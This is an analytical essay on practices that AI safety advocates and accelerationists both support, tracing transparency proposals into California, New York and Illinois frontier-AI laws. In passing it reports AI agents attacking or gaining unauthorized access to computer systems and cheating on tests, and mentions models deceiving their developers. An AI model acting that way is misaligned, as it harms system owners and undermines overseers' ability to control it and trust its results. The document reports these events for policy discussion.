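# Where AI safety advocates and accelerationists agree on specific practices

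## The two camps and what it means to agree on a practice

Accelerationists and safety advocates disagree about how fast companies should build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and whether governments should make them slow down. Accelerationists believe that people should develop AI as fast as possible, or at least that slowing it does more harm than good. Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and that companies and governments should constrain its development to prevent one, slowing it if necessary.

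The argument is several years old, but in September 2026 it reached the top of American politics. On September 12, the leaders of four rival AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). President Donald Trump responded with a post alleging a "conspiracy" against AI and declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Hashim, Irwin and Ford, in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (2026), contrasted his post with polls in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Basu, in *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026), called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year".

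Still, people on the two sides sometimes support the same concrete rule. Both may want AI companies to publish how they test their models, or want a ban on software that makes fake sexual images of real people. Knowing who is on each side helps us tell whether they really agree, and on what.

### Who wants AI to go faster

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as an internet movement. A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) gave two distinct arguments for it.

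One argument starts from thermodynamics. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings and use it up. Life does this well, intelligence does it better, and markets do it on the scale of a whole civilization. On this view, physics favors growth, and the movement wants to help it along. Its founders have no particular attachment to biology and expect intelligence to need other materials to spread to the stars. A reader objected beneath the post that a doctor could use the same reasoning to leave a cancer untreated. The objection seems fair, since an outcome isn't good just because physics favors it.

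The other argument does not depend on the physics, and many people with no view about entropy believe something like it. A regulator has incomplete information and a simple model of a complicated society, so its interventions don't work as intended. Many competitors trying different things find out sooner what a new technology is good for, and heavy regulation reduces that variety.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave accelerationism its best-known statement. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". His argument for AI rests mostly on medicine and everyday safety. He says AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so any deceleration "will cost lives". He calls the precautionary principle an enemy, and he lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and even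 "risk management" among the names used for a campaign against technology. He also counts regulatory capture and monopolies as enemies, so he would have two reasons to object to a safety rule that only large companies can afford to follow.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political network that promotes these views, received $25 million each from Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman. Gage writes that the network's backers believe regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China.

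They also have allies in government. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, reported Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, took a slightly different position. Basu reported that when the company leaders asked for a slower pace, Sacks told them to slow themselves down and leave Washington out of it. He also argued that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so he was hardly recommending one. But his complaint was about compulsion, and someone who objects to compulsion may not object to a company adopting the same practice by choice.

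### Who wants AI constrained

Safety advocates range from people who want to halt the most advanced AI work to people who do that work themselves. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark (2025), distinguishes those who want to "race to superintelligence safely" from those who do not want to race at all. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Tegmark describes the first group as believing that someone will build it anyway, so their own company or country should be first. They tend to favor voluntary commitments, while opponents of the race tend to want binding standards like those drug companies face. As evidence of the split, Tegmark notes that the heads of leading AI companies signed a 2023 warning about extinction, but none of the American ones he invited would sign a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

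Several people who replied to Tegmark disliked the picture. One complained that it left out his position, which was to try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Others pointed out that the groups seeking a moratorium, including PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI, disagree about what should happen after they get one.

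At the far end of this range, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence, pause advanced development and imprison violators for up to 20 years, Basu reported. At the other end is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities while his company went on training models. He was explicit that "pacing" does not mean halting. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

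### Who stands between them

Some people fit neither description. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration" in 2023, which means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect it to spread slowly through society, as electricity did. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) presented the debate as having many perspectives rather than two clear sides, and Gage counted six factions.

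The division into two camps is therefore a simplification, tolerable when the question is strictly about pace and concerns people rather than organizations. It would be wrong to place OpenAI in either camp, for example, because its president helped pay for the accelerationist network, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he agreed with Amodei about pacing.

### Values, forecasts and practices

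People can agree or disagree about AI at three levels.

- **Values** concern what matters and how much. How should one weigh lives that AI could save next year against lives at stake later? Would a future without biological humans be a loss?
- **Forecasts** concern what will happen. How likely is a catastrophe? Would Chinese developers overtake American ones if the Americans slowed?
- **Practices** are specific acts that a developer, a user or a government must do or must not do, stated precisely enough that someone can check compliance.

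A practice must be specific enough that someone could show a company had failed to follow it, as with "Report any theft of a model to a named public authority within 72 hours." "Develop AI responsibly" is too vague to count.

People can agree at one level and still disagree at the next. Amodei and Andreessen both care that people are dying of diseases AI could cure, and Amodei has mentioned that his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. But their forecasts differ. Amodei also changed his own position, though as far as one can tell his values stayed the same. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked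 computer systems unrelated to their task.

People can agree on a practice without agreeing on forecasts. For example, both camps can support a rule that a developer must protect the trained parameters of its best model from theft. A safety advocate might support it because a stolen model could help someone build a weapon, and an accelerationist because Chinese actors might steal the model. People have a practice-level agreement when they support the same practice, whatever their reasons, despite disagreeing about how fast AI should advance.

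### Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the theory of such agreements for courts in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). Judges disagree about liberty, equality and much else, but they still have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. Sunstein argued that they do this through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they settle on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on deep principle. His examples come from politics as much as from law. People support protecting endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, want stable ecosystems, or hope that some obscure plant will yield a medicine. They can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour without sharing a theory of punishment.

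This suggests looking for agreement on particulars, whereas people who disagree often look for a general principle that everyone can accept. Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when participants in the law disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

The same name also covers a looser sort of agreement, in which people agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, people agree that murder is wrong but are divided on abortion. Sunstein noted that Congress could often create regulatory agencies only because legislators agreed on words such as "feasible" or "a margin of safety", which left people outside the agreement to decide what the words meant. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on abstract formulations from agreement on particular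 doctrines and practices. Sunstein valued both, and a country could hardly write a constitution without the abstract kind. In the dispute over AI's pace, though, abstract agreement is misleading, because Trump, Amodei and Sanders could all endorse the statement "AI must be safe" and still disagree about what it requires.

Sunstein's idea is easy to confuse with the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and moral philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for reasons found in their own outlook. Sunstein said that Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions, while he himself was interested in how people who disagree about abstractions can agree on particular cases. An accelerationist and a safety advocate, for example, can both want models protected from theft without sharing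 any principles of justice.

In a bargain, by contrast, each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. Suppose safety advocates accepted preemption, in which a federal law displaces state AI laws, in return for a federal duty to test models. Each side would then support only its own half of the package on the merits. An agreement is a bargain if either side would stop supporting the practice once the other offered nothing for it. Such an agreement is in danger as soon as one side fails to deliver, whereas a practice that each side wants for its own reasons can survive bad faith but is at risk if one side's reasons change.

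### From one AI dispute to another

In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to the divide between people concerned with AI's near-term harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people concerned with the long-term dangers of much more powerful systems. They proposed that the two groups set aside their theoretical differences and push together for policies both could use, such as measures against AI-generated disinformation. They thought such an agreement made sense when the underlying dispute would not be settled soon and a practical problem was urgent.

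In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, Arnold and Toner (2024) later made a similar but more specific proposal to people they called "doomers" and "ethicists". It included independent audits of AI companies, a public system for tracking AI incidents, disclosure of test results, and clear rules on who pays when AI does damage.

The idea carries over only partly to a dispute about pace. The near-term and long-term groups competed for attention, but both wanted AI regulated and each could gain from a common front. Arnold and Toner said that the groups' feud was leaving industry lobbyists with less opposition. Accelerationists are, more or less, the people that common front was meant to defeat, so they have no reason to join it for the sake of influence. The condition of urgency is also doubtful, since Stix and Maas admitted that they were assuming it, and accelerationists dispute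 it.

The narrower claim that people can want the same practice for different reasons does carry over, and so does a warning from Stix and Maas. They feared that a carelessly worded agreement would settle on a vague principle, which would stifle the argument about fundamentals without producing any policy. They also expected such agreements to be brittle, because parties who have never examined their differences cannot tell where the agreement will fail.

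### A worked illustration

Some arithmetic helps to show which practices can win support from both sides. Suppose a person backs a practice whenever

p · r · L + b > c

where p is the chance this person gives to an AI catastrophe, r is the share of that chance the practice would remove, L is the size of the loss, b is the practice's other benefits, and c is its cost.

This example uses made-up numbers and measures losses in days of AI progress. Both people put the loss from a catastrophe at L = 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The worried person puts the probability of catastrophe at p = 20%, and the doubtful person puts it at p = 0.1%. For a practice that removed the entire risk (r = 1), the worried person would give up to 2,000 days of progress, and the doubtful person up to 10.

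In the table, a safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public authority about serious failures or near misses. In a third-party audit, an independent organization examines a developer's models or safety practices.

| Practice | r | b | c | Worth to the worried person (p·r·L + b) | Worth to the doubtful person (p·r·L + b) | Who accepts |
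|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | 1% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20.5 | 0.6 | Both |
| Incident reporting | 2% | 1 | 1 | 41 | 1.2 | Both |
| Third-party audit, during development | 5% | 2 | 2 | 102 | 2.5 | Both |
| The same audit, but release waits 30 days for the result | 6% | 2 | 32 | 122 | 2.6 | Worried person only |
| Six-month pause in training | 20% | 0 | 180 | 400 | 2 | Worried person only |

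Practices that take a lot of time don't win both people's support. In general, both accept a practice when its net cost, c − b, is below 10r. Between 10r and 2,000r only the worried person does, and above 2,000r neither does. The two audits differ in a single clause, which is enough to make the doubtful person refuse.

The doubtful person's support also depends almost entirely on b. If b were zero, this person would refuse every practice in the table. So the practices that both accept are mostly ones worth adopting for other benefits, such as catching faults that customers would have hit or keeping trade secrets from a competitor. An advocate who wants an accelerationist's support would do better to talk about those benefits than about extinction.

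The result is sensitive to L. If the loss is a thousand times larger, which many people would think modest for human extinction, the six-month pause is worth 2,000 units to the doubtful person against a cost of 180. A low p alone is not enough to justify refusing a pause. An accelerationist who refuses one must believe something more, perhaps that p is far lower still, that a day's delay costs much more than the illustration allows, as Andreessen implies when he counts it in lives, or that r is negative because a slowdown would hand the lead to less careful developers. The camps differ over r and c as well as p. Amodei also takes the concern about less careful developers seriously. In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, he wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

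### Can anyone separate practice from pace?

One objection to this is that almost every safety practice affects the pace of AI development. Tests use staff and computing power that could have gone into the next model, and audits and reports take time. On this view, people who disagree about pace cannot agree on practices separately, because their choice of practices also determines the pace.

Amodei's essay gives the objection some force. He defined pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it. By that definition, a slowdown consists of safety practices. His first step is for each frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. An accelerationist might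 accept the evaluators as an ordinary audit, but Amodei described them as the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, so anyone who accepts them also helps create the means to verify a slowdown.

The usual reply is that the effect on pace is a matter of degree. The inequality already includes delay as a downside, and it can hold even when that downside is greater than zero. Two people can disagree about a six-month pause and still agree that an audit is worth a two-day delay. This reply seems right, though limited, and it refutes the claim that agreement is impossible.

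Two worries remain. First, small delays add up, and fifty practices that take two days each would take more than three months in total. Second, accepting one practice can make later ones more likely. Suppose the doubtful person sees a 5% chance that accepting auditors will lead to the six-month pause. That adds 9 units (5% of 180) to the audit's downside, raising it to 11 against a benefit of 2.5, so the doubtful person refuses. The worried person would count the same chance as a reason to accept. An advocate of a halt may instead fear that a set of easy, respectable practices will make the race look responsible and so prolong it.

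Every practice probably affects the pace of AI development, and an agreement that depends on pretending otherwise will not last long. But some practices affect pace little enough, and have limited enough later uses, that both sides can tolerate them. Much depends on the wording, including who has to comply. Sacks objected to a law that made a company's competitors slow down, but not to the company slowing itself down.

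### Four questions

Shared wording is easy to come by and often means little. Four questions help to tell it from real agreement.

1. **Did people from both camps endorse the same text?** Two speeches that both praise "testing" do not count for much, because the speakers may have different tests in mind. A joint statement or a vote on a bill is better evidence. It matters who signed, and whether they still disagreed about pace when they did.
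2. **Does the agreement survive once someone fixes the details?** In the illustration a 30-day wait was enough to end it. When Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's essay, he added that the details "need working through", and Berkowitz doubted that the companies would mean the same thing by "slow".
3. **Does it cost each side something?** A company that promises to do what it already does has conceded nothing. This question pulls against the arithmetic above, since cheap practices are the ones most likely to win support from both sides. A cheap agreement may still be worth having, but it says little about how either side will behave when the price goes up.
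4. **Was it carried out, and did it last?** Companies drop promises when a competitor gets ahead, and governments change hands. A practice that both sides went on supporting after it had become inconvenient is the best evidence of all.

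## Transparency: from a joint proposal by two opponents to state law

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to control how companies trained and released the most powerful AI models. Its author was State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that later took its place. Developers of these models would have had to:

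- set up cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the whole system down before training began;
- assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable;
- hire an independent auditor to check that they had complied.

A new state board would have written guidance and auditing standards. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model. If a model caused a death, damaged property or posed an imminent danger, its developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first offense would have been $10 million.

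OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early research behind modern AI, backed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models when a smaller, specialized one might be just as dangerous, and that it held large models to strict standards even for trivial uses. But he was still open to a law, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

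### Two opponents write a proposal

A few weeks later, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supported it, published an article together in Time magazine. Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left OpenAI that April because he no longer believed the company would handle very powerful AI responsibly. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which the Foundation for American Innovation also carries, they said they still disagreed about the bill but proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

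**Disclosure of new capabilities.** A developer should tell the public when it first sees that a model has gained a major new capability, as defined in the developer's own safety plan. It need not explain how it got there, and it could stay anonymous by reporting through the AI Safety Institute, the federal model-testing body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Timing matters because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. In *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball gave the example of Anthropic, which ranks models by safety level. If it found that a model had moved from the second level to the third, it would announce the fact. Every developer would therefore need a published plan with levels in it.

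**Publication of training goals.** Developers should publish the document that describes how they want a model to behave, as OpenAI does with its "model spec" and Anthropic with its "constitution". Users could then tell a fault from an intended behavior, and outsiders could spot mistakes in the goals. Ball and Kokotajlo's main reason was that people have a democratic right to know what principles a system follows once it is used throughout the economy and the government. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that he was terrified of a future in which everyone relied on AI whose agenda only a few people in one company knew.

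**Publication of safety cases.** A safety case is a developer's explanation of why a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least why it won't cause a catastrophe. Companies would publish these, with redactions, and no regulator would have to approve them. Kokotajlo thought a single paragraph saying that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous would do for a weak model, but he wanted many pages of experiments for a stronger one. People had accused him of "safety washing" for using the term so loosely, since other industries expect a safety case to be rigorous. He replied that standards would rise on their own as the public asked harder questions and companies' press offices went to their researchers for answers. That might happen, but only if the public asks and companies feel they must reply.

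**Whistleblower protection.** Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the law to protect employees who report lawbreaking or extreme risks, and they considered the last version of SB 1047 a good place to start. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he put his shares in the company at risk by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize it. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the story became public. Ball considered whistleblower protection the essential measure because their proposal had no government inspectors, so only an employee could reveal that a company was ignoring its own published plan.

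### Why they thought disclosure had less downside

Ball and Kokotajlo called transparency "lower-downside and more likely to gain widespread support" than other rules. They argued that nobody knew how capable AI would become within a decade, and that the people with the best information worked at a handful of companies that had largely stopped publishing their research. A misinformed public might pass "clueless laws", or legislators might fail to act when they should.

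A disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to settle that question first, and its benefit doesn't depend on believing in catastrophe. If AI turns out to be fairly harmless, companies will have wasted some staff time, and if it doesn't, people will find out earlier. SB 1047 could have stopped a release, so a mistaken judgment would have kept a useful product from the public.

Disclosures can help competitors and attackers. Ball worried about giving away companies' intellectual property, so the proposal covers the existence of a new capability but not the method behind it.

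Ball and Kokotajlo also shared a fear that a few people would control the most powerful systems. Ball imagined that only an intelligence agency, a trading firm and a drug company would have superintelligence. Kokotajlo imagined leaders with an army of AI systems more obedient than any dictator's soldiers. Sunstein's theory doesn't require people to have that much in common, and an accelerationist without this fear might find the proposal less attractive. Ball also wasn't an accelerationist in Andreessen's sense. He thought that people exaggerated both the promise and the danger of AI, because institutions take a long time to adopt anything. The article is good evidence that opponents in a fight over regulation could sign the same text, but weaker evidence about the two camps as a whole.

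They disagreed about what should come afterward. Ball wanted companies to mostly govern themselves for the next few years and was skeptical of "the whole guardrails concept". Kokotajlo wanted to move decisions from companies to the government, and he thought transparency would prepare the way for "more competent weighty regulations". Each could expect the disclosed facts to support his own view, but at most one of them could be right, and their agreement had not yet been tested against any facts.

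### The California report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how to govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill but supplied most of the reasoning for the next one. Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, both reviewed the draft. Their reviews don't imply endorsement, but they do show that the group sought criticism from people with very different forecasts.

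They found that the major developers disclosed little. On an index of disclosure in 2024, the developers' average score was 31% for how they reduce risks and 15% for their models' effects on society. Ball and Kokotajlo had called disclosure low-cost, and the California group supported that claim by saying that companies already produce much of this information for internal use, so publishing it takes little extra work. The group thought the industry was so far from good practice that it could become more open without giving up much security or secrecy.

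The group, whose motto was "trust but verify", also went further than Ball and Kokotajlo. Developers don't fully understand their own models, which limits what they can disclose, so the group wanted independent assessors, with legal protection for outside researchers whom companies threaten to ban. It also proposed that companies report serious incidents to the government, and it asked whether whistleblower protection should cover contractors and reports of risks that involve no lawbreaking.

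### What became law

Wiener rebuilt his new bill, SB 53, around the report in July 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Senate had already passed an earlier version 37 to 0. It approved the final text 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which legislators passed in June 2025. The technology industry then lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked for a weaker version (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Under an unusual arrangement, she signed the original in December and legislators promised to amend it afterward. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

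The table compares the four 2024 measures with the two laws. The California text comes from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York text from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Measure proposed in 2024 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
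| Tell the public when a major new capability first appears | Large developers publish summaries of risk assessments "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a model. They also send the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. | Same duties, with the confidential summaries going to a new state office | Weakened. The state may learn early, but the public learns at release. |
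| Publish training goals | No such duty. Developers list a model's "intended uses". | Same | Dropped |
| Publish safety cases, with no regulatory approval | Large developers publish a safety framework, plus the summaries above, with redactions. No approval needed. | Same, but the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject | Weakened. A summary of test results need not argue that the model is safe. |
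| Protect whistleblowers | Developers may not retaliate against employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of serious incidents. Large ones must offer an anonymous internal channel. | No whistleblower section | Narrowed in California, dropped in New York |

SB 53 entirely omits the proposal's measure on training goals, although two leading companies already followed it. Its whistleblower clause is strong for the people it covers. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But a programmer outside the safety team gets only the ordinary protections of California labor law, and Wiener removed contractors from the bill in response to its opponents.

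SB 53 also makes developers' voluntary safety promises enforceable, which Ball and Kokotajlo did not list. A large developer that breaks its own published framework, or lies about following it, can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Each fine is small, at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and an earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million.

That earlier draft would also have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed them, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). New York's amendments weakened its bill in similar ways. The original bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and the amended law lowers them to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*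 notes that the law also lacks the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. New York did keep its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, while California allows 15 days.

Illinois then restored the audit requirement. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first such requirement in any state. The audits begin in 2028, two years before California's would have. The law also protects whistleblowers. MeriTalk reported that it passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, so a stronger bill doesn't always get fewer votes.

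### Who supported these laws and who put up with them

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to register support for SB 53 with the California committee. Two months earlier, it had called for a public safety framework, a report on each model's tests, and a ban on lying about compliance in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The proposal did not include early disclosure of capabilities or publication of training goals. Anthropic also argued that the rules should not slow AI's benefits and that one catastrophic failure "could halt progress for decades", which are points that would appeal to an accelerationist.

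In its letter to the committee, Anthropic gave a more practical reason. It wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and several competitors already followed, and that without a law, competition might tempt companies to abandon them. The bill therefore required little change in what Anthropic was doing, but it did remove the company's freedom to stop. In the same letter, Anthropic criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

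Safety groups also supported the bill, even though it was much weaker than the one they had lost. Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project were among its sponsors, and supporters included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz registered no position with the committee. In August 2025 OpenAI had written to Newsom to ask that California treat a developer as compliant if it joined a comparable federal or European arrangement. SB 53 grants a small part of that request by letting the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own. OpenAI at most acquiesced to the law, since it had wanted a different arrangement.

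OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke well of the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, but by then legislators had agreed to weaken it. Leading the Future, the accelerationists' political network, opposed the act and chose its sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, as the first candidate it would try to defeat in a race for Congress. Committed accelerationists fairly clearly did not support the New York law.

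Trade groups opposed SB 53 in more detail. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the committee that a $1 million penalty was too much for a paperwork error, that hackers might steal the confidential risk summaries, and that companies should get 60 days to fix a violation. They also objected that the bill exempted small developers, even though DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had shown that a small developer could build a powerful model. Accelerationists more often complain that safety rules crush small companies. Exempting small developers had been the way to answer that complaint, so a legislator can't satisfy both objections.

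### Is disclosure just what was left?

A skeptic can explain these laws without any agreement between the two sides. SB 1047 had a regulator, a power to block releases, a shutdown requirement and audits. Opponents got these removed, leaving a requirement to publish documents that the largest companies were mostly writing anyway. SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice. The committee's staff noted that the bill set no particular standards for these frameworks, so a developer with a vague one can fully comply with the law.

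Even people who campaign for transparency tend to treat it as second best. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* called it the only viable check "in the absence of binding regulation". The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most existing frameworks were "inadequate, barely better than nothing". Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Ball and Kokotajlo for the podcast, liked their proposal but doubted that companies would follow it in good faith, and still wanted mandatory outside testing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged the danger that some scholars call "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real change.

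Supporters reply that disclosure gives policymakers evidence for deciding whether further regulation is warranted. Anthropic made this argument, and Kokotajlo made a similar one. The argument has some merit. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. SB 53 forbids large developers from doing either with a model above the computing threshold.

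The reply is only as good as the evidence, however, and the public gets only summaries, with redactions. Incident reports, internal risk assessments and whistleblower reports go to state officials, and California exempts them from its public records law. The committee's staff warned that as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could be trained with fewer operations than the threshold of 10²⁶ and so fall outside the law. California's technology department must review the definitions each year but can only recommend changes.

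The Illinois audits give little support to the reply that weaker rules lead to stronger ones, because legislators in California had wanted audits since SB 1047 and didn't need new disclosures to think of them. The audits also leave each company to choose its own standards, since they only check whether the company keeps to them, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

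### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and there is little public record of how it has worked. California's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 1, 2027. The New York and Illinois laws take effect that same day, and New York's first summary comes a year later.

The clearest effect so far is that other states copied California's law. New York's amendments adopted its definitions and thresholds, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). After Illinois passed its own law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described the three laws as a de facto national standard, although Congress could still override them.

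Events in 2026 also exposed a gap in SB 53. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Unless that clause applied, a company probably would not have had to report incidents like these. Wiener had limited the definition to actual harm to win over opponents.

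By September the laws' sponsors wanted more. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), Wiener, Bores, Andrew Gounardes of New York, and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois cited recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. They called on the frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outside parties could verify. They wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

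Kokotajlo had hoped for roughly this sequence, in which people learn what AI systems are doing and then demand stronger measures. An accelerationist may see it as a reason never to accept the first measure, since the sponsors who wrote modest disclosure laws were asking for a slowdown within a year of the first law. They addressed their request to companies, not to a legislature, but added that it did not replace "robust actions" by governments.

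## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

A year after his article with Dean Ball, Daniel Kokotajlo signed another text with people he disagreed with, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. Kokotajlo's team had published "AI 2027" in April 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor had published "AI as Normal Technology" two weeks later. Both forecasts were widely read, and readers came to treat them as opposites.

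### Two forecasts

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI chiefly to speed up AI research. In early 2026 its models make its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. By January 2027 progress is three times as fast, and over that year the models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for this, but their median estimates were later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as that much detail allowed. He thought a specific hypothesis could be worth writing down even if it was unlikely.

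Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organizations have to adapt to it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Because they think AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about how fast companies improve their models.

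The two teams disagreed about how much AI is used now, as well as about its future. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replied that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor later cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

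The AI Futures Project had a better argument about AI companies, which know how to use their own models and face few rules about doing so. If AI can do AI research, slow adoption in hospitals won't delay the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need to learn from real-world use.

### Why a middle ground is hard to find

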